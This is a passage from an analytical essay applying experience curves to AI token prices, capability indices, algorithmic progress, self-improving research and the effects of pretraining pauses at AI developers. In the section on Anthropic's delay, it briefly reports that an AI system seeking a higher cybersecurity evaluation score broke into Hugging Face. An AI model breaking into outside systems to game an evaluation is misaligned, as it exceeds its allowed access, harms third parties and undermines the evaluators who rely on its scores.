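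When sales growth slows, cumulative sales keep growing faster than annual sales for a while, because the earlier total is still small. If sales had already been growing 6-fold a year for some time before 2024, cumulative sales would have grown about 3.9-fold in 2024 and 2.9-fold in 2025. Over the whole period of Roodman's price data, they would have grown about 3.8-fold a year, which lowers the learning rate from 86% to 73%. For the science test in *The Price of Progress*, which covers a shorter period, the same correction lowers the rate from 72% to 63%.

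Chips also have more than one kind of output. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends on a chip's memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. With a 13-fold fall in price, these growth rates imply learning rates of 69% and 84%, respectively. Tokens sold might be a better measure of experience than any of these, since customers pay for tokens, but using it would require sales figures for the whole industry.

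### Why such steep rates suggest other causes

Matching the periods lowers the rates, but those for a fixed score stay far above both the 20% that wartime planners used and the 14% that Lafond and colleagues estimated for wartime labour after allowing for a time trend.

Exponents above 1 would be very strange in a factory, because each doubling of total output would cut the unit cost by more than half. With an exponent of 1.6, a manufacturer could build an unlimited number of aircraft for about 2.3 times the cost of the first one.

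Software can behave in this way because a better method, once found, applies to every later answer. But the saving then comes from finding the method, which doesn't require producing any particular number of answers. Zhu's price record fits this description. A Liberty yard got faster at building the same ship, whereas half of the total price fall came in two months, February and September 2025, from new models entering the market while the prices of existing models barely changed.

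In Nordhaus's formula, a time trend adds to the effect of experience and can produce such exponents. Suppose the true learning rate for AI is 20% and training compute is the right measure of experience. Compute growth of 5-fold a year would then lower the price about 1.7-fold a year, and other causes would have to lower it another 7.7-fold to produce the full 13-fold decline. On a logarithmic scale, experience would account for about a fifth of the decline. If the right measure were chips sold, which grow 2.5-fold a year, experience would account for about a ninth.

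A defender of the steep curve could reply that AI developers learn faster than shipbuilders did. The price data don't rule this out, because compute and time have risen together. The slower growth in chip sales after 2023 offers a weak test. If total chip sales drove prices, and 6-fold growth produced a 13-fold fall in prices in 2023, then 2.9-fold growth in 2025 should have produced a fall of only about 4.6-fold.

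The evidence on whether prices slowed that much is mixed. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than 10-fold a year between April 2023 and March 2025. Prices fell somewhat more slowly in the later period of *The Price of Progress*, and much more slowly in Zhu's. But CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post from a neuroscience software firm, estimates that the price of a given level of performance is about a thirtieth of what it was a year earlier, and finds that the decline is accelerating. These sources differ in tests, units, methods and dates, so comparing them can't show whether the slowdown in chips had any effect.

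### Chips, algorithms and margins

Measuring the causes of falling prices separately works better. *The Price of Progress* does this using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition should push its price close to the cost of the computing. The fall in these prices should therefore mostly reflect better chips and algorithms. Dividing this fall by the fall in chip prices leaves the contribution of algorithms. Dividing the fall for all models by the fall for open-weight models gives a rough estimate of how much shrinking profit margins contributed.

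| Yearly price fall | PhD-level science | Competition mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Shrinking margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All three multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

Chips and algorithms contribute almost the same amount on both tests, so the method attributes most of the difference between 5.3-fold and 11.7-fold to shrinking margins. That is plausible, since a company that leads in mathematics can charge more until a rival catches up. But the split is uncertain. On the science test, the 90% range for open-weight models is 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold a year, which easily includes the 5.3-fold figure for all models, so the margin effect there could be zero. Closed models may also have improved faster for technical reasons, which this method would count as shrinking margins.

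The estimate for algorithms also depends on excluding models that earlier ones had already beaten on both price and score. With every open-weight model included, the price on the science test fell only 1.2-fold a year, more slowly than chip prices alone. The 3-fold rate therefore describes the best-value models, not the typical one.

"Algorithms" here includes smaller models, mixture-of-experts designs and better training data. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, so that the small model gets close to the same score with far fewer operations per token. A mixture-of-experts design uses only part of the model for each token.

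Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the training compute needed to reach a given capability about 6-fold each year. That is about twice the rate in *The Price of Progress*, which measures savings in use rather than training. *The Price of Progress* cites a rule of thumb that the compute needed to run a model grows with the square root of the compute used to train it. By that rule, a 6-fold saving in training corresponds to about a 2.4-fold saving in use, which is close to the paper's 3-fold rate.

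Not everyone accepts a figure this low. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for much faster progress in reaching capabilities that some model already has. A reader commenting on the post accepts that the cost of some benchmark scores may have fallen 16- to 26-fold a year, but considers this an overestimate of algorithmic progress because developers tune models to popular benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. The same reader thought 3-fold was too low. Serious estimates therefore differ enough to change which cause looks largest.

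#### Which of these could come from experience

Chips are the most like a wartime product. Factories make them in large numbers, and their learning rate in the table of fits is 16 to 26%, compared with the 20% that Searle found typical of shipyards. But the chip rates include any time trend, and each new generation of chips is a new design.

Experience curves are harder to apply to algorithms. Developers learn from training and running models, so some new methods probably depend on experience. Others come from research that would have happened anyway, or from other companies' published work. Expected sales may also matter more than past output, as they did at the chemicals company that Sinclair and colleagues studied. A developer that expects to serve a billion users has a strong reason to make its models cheaper to run.

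Prices can fall without any learning if companies cut their margins or receive subsidies. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked how much of the decline came from investors covering the companies' losses. Subsidies can distort the level of prices considerably, but they can explain only a small part of a long exponential fall. At 13-fold a year, the price falls about 2,200-fold in three years. If companies charged the full cost at the start of those years and half of it at the end, the true cost fell about 1,100-fold, or 10.3-fold a year. If they charged only a quarter of the cost at the end, it still fell 8.2-fold a year.

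### What a cost forecast can still use

For most purposes, a forecaster should use the price trend over time rather than an experience curve. Prices can be measured directly, whereas an experience curve also requires defining and forecasting experience. The two methods will agree as long as experience keeps growing at its usual rate, as they did in hindcasts of other technologies.

The price trend used in a forecast should depend on how long ago a model first reached the level of performance. If the rate of decline slows steadily from Roodman and Bye's 75-fold a year for a new level to their 4.7-fold for a two-year-old one, the price falls about 350-fold over the two years. Extending the initial rate over both years would give about 5,600-fold, and the 13-fold average would give 169-fold. The average is therefore too low for a capability that appeared last month and too high for one that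 appeared two years ago.

A range matters as much here as it did for solar panels. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies whose costs fell by half each year typically had yearly shocks of about 40 percentage points. With a shock of 0.4 in the logarithm of price, three years of past data and a three-year forecast, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 1 in the forecast logarithm. The middle forecast is a 2,200-fold fall, and the 95% range runs from about 300-fold to 15,000-fold. This range is probably too narrow, because AI prices have fallen much faster than the costs in their data and the forecast ignores the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs. The forecast also assumes that the trend continues.

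The choice of curve matters if spending on compute slows. If training compute starts to grow 2-fold a year instead of 5-fold, the experience curve with an exponent of 1.6 predicts that price declines will slow from 13-fold to 3-fold a year. A curve based only on the date predicts no change. A curve that combines a 20% learning rate with a separate time trend of 7.7-fold a year predicts declines of about 9.7-fold. This last prediction fits the wartime evidence best, but it may be too optimistic, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so the time trend could slow as well.

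For the same reason, a government shouldn't expect the 67% learning rate to apply to chips it buys. Doubling experience by building data centres might lower prices by roughly 14 or 20%, though those rates come from wartime production rather than chips. In the short run, a large order could raise prices, since demand for AI chips already exceeds supply.

Several other changes would break the price trend. Prices fall in steps when companies release new models, so a long pause in releases could stop the decline even if research continued. In Zhu's index, prices did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu concludes that a rate fitted to such a short and uneven period can't support a forecast. If a few companies came to dominate the market, margins could widen again. Small models may also approach a limit on how much they can do with a given number of operations, which could explain the slower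 decline at older levels.

The benchmarks might also stop measuring the same thing. Zhu found signs of training-data contamination in six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, and refitted the capability scale without them. The ranking of models hardly changed, but in one version of the index the yearly price decline shrank from 59% to 32%, because a price index depends on the distances between models on the scale, and those had changed. A forecaster who checks only that two capability indices rank models in the same order could still get the price trend badly wrong.

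The cost of finished work may fall much more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a company using AI for open-ended tasks also pays for failed attempts, checking and a person to approve the result. If a task needs 10 cents of AI and $2 of human review, a 13-fold fall in the AI price lowers the total cost by about 4%. As with Asher's airframes, the slowest-improving part soon makes up most of the total. To predict how AI will change the cost of a service, a forecaster needs a separate estimate for each part of the work, including the parts AI hasn't made cheaper.

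## Whether experience predicts AI capability

A price forecast estimates the cost of a fixed level of performance. People who plan for AI also want to know how well future systems will perform. Wright's law predicts unit cost, so it can't be used to forecast capability until someone decides how to measure it, and capability has no natural unit like a ship or a kilowatt-hour.

### What forecasters measure instead

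The simplest measure of capability is a benchmark score, the percentage of test questions a model gets right. It works for a year or two, until the best models answer nearly every question correctly. Scores can also hide steady improvement. Suppose four successive models assign the right answer to a multiple-choice question probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, while each assigns 35% to one wrong answer. Only the fourth model answers correctly, although the probability of the right answer rose by the same amount each time.

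To compare models over longer periods, Epoch AI combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one index. Its equation is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit better scores 73% and a model two units better scores 88%. Many models took overlapping sets of tests, so the fit puts even models that share no test on the same scale.

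That scale has no true zero. The same scores fit equally well if every C and D rises by 5, so Epoch fixed the scale by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Calling GPT-5 66% more capable would be meaningless, because adding 5 to every value would turn 66% into 16%. Wright's law relates percentage changes, so a forecaster can't put the index into it directly. Differences on the index are still meaningful, such as the best models' gain of about 0.55 units a year, though they depend on the S-shaped curve being a good description.

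METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that has a zero, called the time horizon. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Epoch found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with Epoch's index, so a year's gain of 0.55 units on the index corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long.

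Scaling laws mostly use pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a quarter would have a loss of 1.39. Researchers often quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 2 and 4 in these examples.

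Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool. But he points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. That stage can greatly affect capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

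### Scaling laws and histories

A typical scaling law has the form

L = L_min + a × F^(−c)

where L is the loss, F is the compute used in training, L_min is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and c are fitted constants. This looks like Wright's formula with compute in place of experience, which is probably why people often treat the two as one law. But Z in Wright's formula is everything a producer has ever made, and F is the compute of a single run. A developer that lost all its earlier models and repeated the run with the same data and methods would get about the same loss.

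Researchers can test a scaling law by experiment. They train a set of small models in the same month with the same methods, varying only the size, and then train a much larger one to see whether the fitted line predicted its loss. Such predictions have been accurate even when the experiments used 300 times less compute than the large run. Researchers can't run a similar test on a wartime shipyard, because they can't rebuild Calship's first ships with the cranes already in place to separate the effect of equipment from that of experience.

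Researchers long considered benchmark scores harder to predict than loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law in the training budget if the ratio of training tokens to model size stays fixed. For example, if each tenfold increase in the budget halved the distance between the logarithm of accuracy and zero, three such increases would raise accuracy from 50% to 71%, 84% and then 92%.

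A chart of the best models' capability against their training compute can look like a scaling law, but it is a history, because newer models have better algorithms and data as well as more compute. Epoch separated the two by looking within families of models that Meta trained with the same recipe. Its equation is

C = k × ln F + b

where k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units to the index. Epoch then calculated b for each leading model and found that it rose 0.297 a year. Dividing this by k and taking the exponential gives a compute saving of about 5.9-fold a year, the source of the 6-fold figure for algorithmic progress.

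The estimate of k comes from only three families of four models each. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and algorithmic progress of 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20-fold. A lower k means compute helps less, so better algorithms must account for more of the gain. Once Epoch included the statistical error in each k, the estimates of algorithmic progress ranged from none to 50-fold a year.

### An experience curve in research

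A scaling law has no term for experience, but algorithmic efficiency does build up over time. Call it A. If A rises from 1 to 10, a model needs a tenth of the compute to reach the same capability. Economists who study innovation often describe such progress with an equation like

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R

where dA/dt is how fast efficiency improves and R is research effort, including staff and the computing power they use. β measures how much harder improvements become as A rises. If β is 0, a year's work by the same team always raises efficiency by the same percentage. If β is 1, it always adds the same amount, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of the total.

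Let N be all the research effort so far. In a short time dt, N grows by R × dt, so dividing both sides by R gives

dA/dN = A^(1−β)

Rearranging this to A^(β−1) dA = dN and integrating gives A^β = βN, plus a constant for the efficiency at the start, which matters less as N grows. Therefore

A = (βN)^(1/β)

The compute needed for a fixed capability is proportional to 1/A, and therefore to N^(−1/β). This is Wright's law with compute in place of cost, cumulative research in place of cumulative output, and an experience exponent of 1/β. A β of 1 would give a learning rate of 50%, and a β of about 3.1 the classic 20%.

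The derivation does not include the number of models a developer has trained or the number of questions those models have answered. Output can still help indirectly, since sales pay for research. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI from Epoch AI, uses the same kind of equation for software and chips, and research spending drives both. In that model, better software improves every chip already in use, whereas a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards.

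### How uncertain the exponent is

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that when algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the exponent equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. This ratio already accounts for the possibility that doubling research effort in a given month less than doubles that month's progress. They assume that both efficiency and research effort triple every year, so the exponent is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

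Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, so the table repeats the calculation for several of them. It keeps their assumption that research effort triples each year. The last column concerns AI systems that speed up AI research.

| Algorithmic progress per year | What it describes | Experience exponent | Learning rate | Research gain per index point needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
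| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 | 23% | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 | 44% | 18% |
| 3-fold | Cunningham and colleagues' main case | 1.0 | 50% | 15% |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI's index | 1.6 | 68% | 9% |
| 10-fold | Highest estimate they cite, for all stages of training | 2.1 | 77% | 7% |

The growth of research effort is just as uncertain. It should be an average of the growth in staff, in compute for experiments and in compute for running AI systems that help with research, weighted by developers' spending on each, but developers don't publish those spending shares. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than 3-fold a year. If it grew 10-fold a year and efficiency still tripled, the exponent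 would be 0.48.

The method also assumes that all algorithmic progress comes from the research it counts, with no separate time trend. If half of the yearly gain came from elsewhere, such as university research that developers use for free, the exponent would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the learning rate from 50% to 29%. As long as research effort grew steadily, both exponents would fit past data equally well. Nordhaus found the same problem with ordinary experience curves.

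If AI systems do more of the research, R rises along with A. In the simplest case R is proportional to A, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(2−β). Progress then speeds up without added staff or chips if β is below 1, which means the experience exponent is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a more realistic condition, that the product of the experience exponent, the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, and the effect of capability on research effort must exceed 1.

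To convert efficiency into capability, they assume that each unit increase in the logarithm of compute adds 6.5 points to the published version of Epoch's index, which has smaller units. With an exponent of 1, progress is then self-sustaining if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. They note that Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period when the index rose 16 points. That is about 9% a point, below the 15% threshold, and they consider even this too high. They conclude that progress was not yet self-sustaining but that the effect is growing.

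The table suggests that this conclusion is fragile. At 9% a point, it changes if algorithmic progress is faster than about 7-fold a year, which is well inside Epoch's range. An error in the slope would have a similar effect. The slope may be too high because it comes from comparing many models, and the ones with more compute also tend to have better algorithms.

### Gains that depend on scale

Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others that found algorithmic progress of about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. Small-scale estimates also disagree. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch's method assumes the same rate at every scale because Epoch had too little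 data to test this.

New methods may be of little use without more compute. Analysts usually assume that capability depends on A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, in which a better algorithm helps only if the training run is large enough to use it. If A and T are both 100, both formulas give 10,000. Raising only A to 1,000 increases the first result to 100,000 but leaves the second at 10,000. If T then rises to 1,000 as well, both give a million.

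Under the second formula, research done while compute is scarce seems to add no capability until a larger run becomes affordable, when the gains arrive all at once. An analyst who plotted capability against cumulative research would see a long plateau followed by a jump. The extreme version is unlikely to be true, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason for the pattern. Researchers may have concentrated on methods for very large runs because they expected to have the compute for them. If compute stopped growing, they could look for methods that work at the existing scale.

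Some parts of training may also improve faster than others. Suppose two stages each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls to 55% of its original level. Another tenfold improvement in the same stage lowers it only to 50.5%, for the reason Asher gave about assembly and machining. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls on whatever AI can't yet improve.

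### Years or cumulative investment

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relates time horizons to effective compute. In an online discussion of the group's model, one critic argued that a straight line against calendar time would work better, at least until investment collapsed or AI greatly accelerated research. The critic cited Moore's law as evidence. Chip progress up to 2010 fits poorly against the industry's yearly revenue and investment, much better against cumulative investment, and slightly better still against the calendar year. Assuming a three-year delay before investment takes effect made no important difference.

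Another participant objected that if a very large change in investment would break the trend, a moderate one should bend it. This is a good objection, and the wartime evidence supports it, since both experience and the passage of time seem to have lowered costs. It is also weak evidence that the year fits slightly better than cumulative investment, because chip investment grew fairly steadily, and hindcasts of other technologies show that the two methods perform almost equally well in that case. The critic ended the comparison in 2010, when the original form of Moore's law stopped holding, and accepted that cumulative investment would probably do better afterwards, but thought this would be only because companies invested less once progress had slowed.

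In the same exchange, participants noted that each doubling of cumulative investment in chips had produced more progress over time, although one would expect less as the easy improvements ran out. They suggested that better chips help engineers design the next ones, or that some steps have to happen one after another and so take time whatever the budget. A simpler possibility, based on Nordhaus's formula, is that part of the progress comes with time alone, in which case the apparent exponent rises whenever cumulative investment starts to grow more slowly.

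A third participant thought time horizons should not be compared with chips, because chips follow an industrial learning curve and time horizons follow scaling laws. On this view, the size of the input is the natural variable to predict time horizons from. That is right for models trained with the same methods. But effective compute also includes algorithmic progress, which accumulates through research, so forecasters who use it must still choose whether to predict that progress from dates or from investment.

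### The break in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 (2022), on the same held-out sample of its own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

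Progress in 2026 was seven times as fast as the 2022–2025 trend, which neither a scaling law nor an experience curve would predict from steady growth in inputs. If compute grows by the same percentage each year, the avoidable part of the loss also shrinks by a constant percentage, so the yearly improvement should get smaller. Cumulative research or compute is a sum over many years, so its growth rate is very unlikely to change sevenfold suddenly.

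The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding better methods. On this account, it then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, in much larger runs on computing power it had not been able to use. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. A scaling law can easily account for this, because the loss depends on the size and methods of each run, not on how long the company has been working. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

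Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that pretraining hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. He points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token would rise even if the model were just as good. The early trend would then look flatter than it was. The sample of code is also small. These problems could distort the factor of seven, but Mowshowitz doubts that they explain the shape of the graph.

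A third explanation is that AI systems have sped up the research. The two fitted lines are consistent with both this and a catch-up, since either would start a steep decline at about the same time. The capability indices did not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have suggested, as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a better pretrained model may not gain as much on tests.

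### Earlier breaks in the trend

The indices have also had breaks in trend. Epoch's index rose 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. This result would be weak on its own, because when Epoch tested its detection method on artificial data with no breaks, the method found one 38% of the time on average. But METR's time horizons also began to grow faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum article, reports that their doubling time fell from about 7 months to about 3.5 for models released since 2024, which raised growth from 3.3-fold a year to about 10-fold.

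A likely cause of the acceleration in AI capabilities is reasoning models, which developers train with much more reinforcement learning and which write out long chains of steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the acceleration began at about the time these models arrived. It finds no acceleration on an index based on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task. A forecaster who extended the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, and nothing in the earlier data showed that a new kind of training was coming.

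Progress at Anthropic sped up later. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, so large-scale reinforcement learning may simply have reached Anthropic a year later. Few people credited AI coding assistants with the earlier speedup, because they were not yet good enough.

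In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) notes that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace although its training compute did not grow any faster. This counts against the extreme view that extra research labour achieves almost nothing without a matching increase in compute. It doesn't rule out a limit at several times today's pace, or algorithms that work only in larger runs. Davidson also points out that people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up have to explain it some other way, perhaps by concluding that a given amount of research now produces more progress. If nostalgebraist is right, reinforcement learning had this effect for a while, and the research equation's exponent from those years would be too high for the years that follow.

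### Forecasts scored against events

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too, though by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that expecting their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have produced good forecasts.

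A forecast can identify the causes of AI progress and still misjudge its speed, as Todd's did. In a March 2025 article, he correctly predicted that larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, more computing at the time of answering and better software for AI agents would all keep working. But his figures for what a continued trend would mean by the end of 2026 were too low. Although many readers accused the article of accepting company leaders' hype, he now thinks it underestimated the rate of progress.

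These forecasts all cover the same 18 months, so they are closer to one test than to dozens. Reinforcement learning and agents happened to do well in that period, and everyone who underestimated them made the same mistake. The scores are good evidence that trend lines from 2024 were too cautious, but they can't show whether today's are too.

AI models look less capable on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from capability scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the measured horizons lagged by about a year and a half. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than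 the extrapolation predicted, so the gap was widening.

Todd and Naam can both be right, because AI can improve faster than people expected and still fall far short of its benchmark results on messy tasks inside companies. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code where a computer can check the result, from broad ones that raise economic output. If developers mainly improve AI's narrow capabilities, a capability index built from benchmarks could keep accelerating while the length of real projects that AI can finish grows much more slowly.

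## Knowledge loss, disruption and spillovers among AI developers

Like Wright's formula, which uses cumulative output, an equation that predicts AI capability from cumulative research assumes that knowledge never shrinks and stays with whoever did the work. Neither assumption held up well in factories. Lockheed lost some of its experience when workers changed jobs, and shipyards that opened late started with some of what the older yards had learned. AI developers might lose less knowledge than Lockheed did and share more than the shipyards, because most of what they make is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

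### What a developer can lose

A developer can store a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, along with the code and the training data, and they will work as well in ten years as they do today. The retention factor λ is 1 for this part of a developer's knowledge.

The weights don't contain everything a developer knows, though. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases of model weights and found that none came with the full recipe for the training data, so outsiders can run these models but can't repeat the training. Running them also takes skill that isn't in the file. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of benchmark scores, warns that companies hosting other developers' models sometimes introduce bugs that subtly lower performance. Since the weights are identical, the loss must come from missing know-how.

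Staff could take that kind of know-how with them when they leave. Nobody appears to have measured how much an AI developer loses this way, and there is no published λ for one. AI developers don't publish anything like the labour records that Benkard had from Lockheed, and their product changes with each model.

The best-known departure suggests that a developer can lose little when researchers leave. A group of OpenAI researchers left and founded Anthropic in 2021, taking their experience with them without any obvious collapse at OpenAI. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model. But OpenAI kept hiring and buying chips throughout, so nobody can tell how much further it would have got if the researchers had stayed.

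A stall in progress is also only weak evidence of forgetting. If gw is right, OpenAI's researchers kept finding better methods throughout the company's long pretraining plateau, even though a chart of that period looks like one from a factory where learning has stopped.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Work at AI companies sometimes stops, as it did at Lockheed during the strike. In 2026 an AI system trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In September, Fortune (2026) reported on temporary changes of pace at Anthropic. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published an estimate of what it lost from the interruption.

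Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's next delay in November, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

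The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress gives a much smaller figure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

#### Where the other 39 days go

The model's milestones depend on effective compute. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that an automated coder, for example, arrives when effective compute reaches the level they think it requires. A delay therefore postpones a milestone only if it slows the growth of effective compute.

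Delaying a training run slows that growth very little, because research continues in the meantime. If algorithmic progress runs at Epoch AI's 6-fold a year, a run delayed six weeks, from November to January, gets about 23% more effective compute from the same number of operations (6^(6/52) ≈ 1.23). Anthropic's loss is six weeks of research help from the model it would otherwise have had.

That loss can be small, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the missing model would have made research faster by a share s. Over 42 days without it, the company falls behind by 42 × s days of work at its old speed, and once the model arrives it needs 42 × s/(1 + s) days to catch up. That is 2.4 days if s is 6%, 7 days if s is 20%, and 21 days if the model would have doubled the speed of research.

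The answer therefore depends on how much the next model would help, and there is a case for a number above 6%. GPT-5.5 is about 8 points above GPT-5 on Epoch's published index. Cunningham and colleagues derived a figure of 9% more research effort per point from Anthropic's engineers, though they thought it was too high. At that rate, a gain of 8 points would double research effort.

There are good reasons to expect much less than that. Faster engineers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. The company can also keep improving its existing models through later stages of training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a pretraining delay would hardly matter. But the delay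 would matter more than the model implies if some lessons can come only from very large runs.

The same model gives longer delays when a restriction affects research directly. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period when AI is automating AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 14-day wait causes a longer setback than a one-time 42-day delay because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that even a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by only about four months, because staff keep working with a model that is only slightly behind.

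In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that AI companies use for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this research before the cap.

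All these figures come from a model, and no one has yet compared them with what happened after a real pause. Anthropic's delay won't isolate the effect of a pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, so any slowdown in its progress during 2027 could come from that move. Benkard's study suggests that reassigning experienced people can reduce productivity.

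Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they describe different things. Anthropic's customers will get the next model about six weeks late, which is a large part of a lead of a few months. When AI becomes dangerous depends on research, which didn't stop. A strike at Lockheed was different because it stopped the production line, and aircraft workers learned by building aircraft.

### New methods and restricted chips

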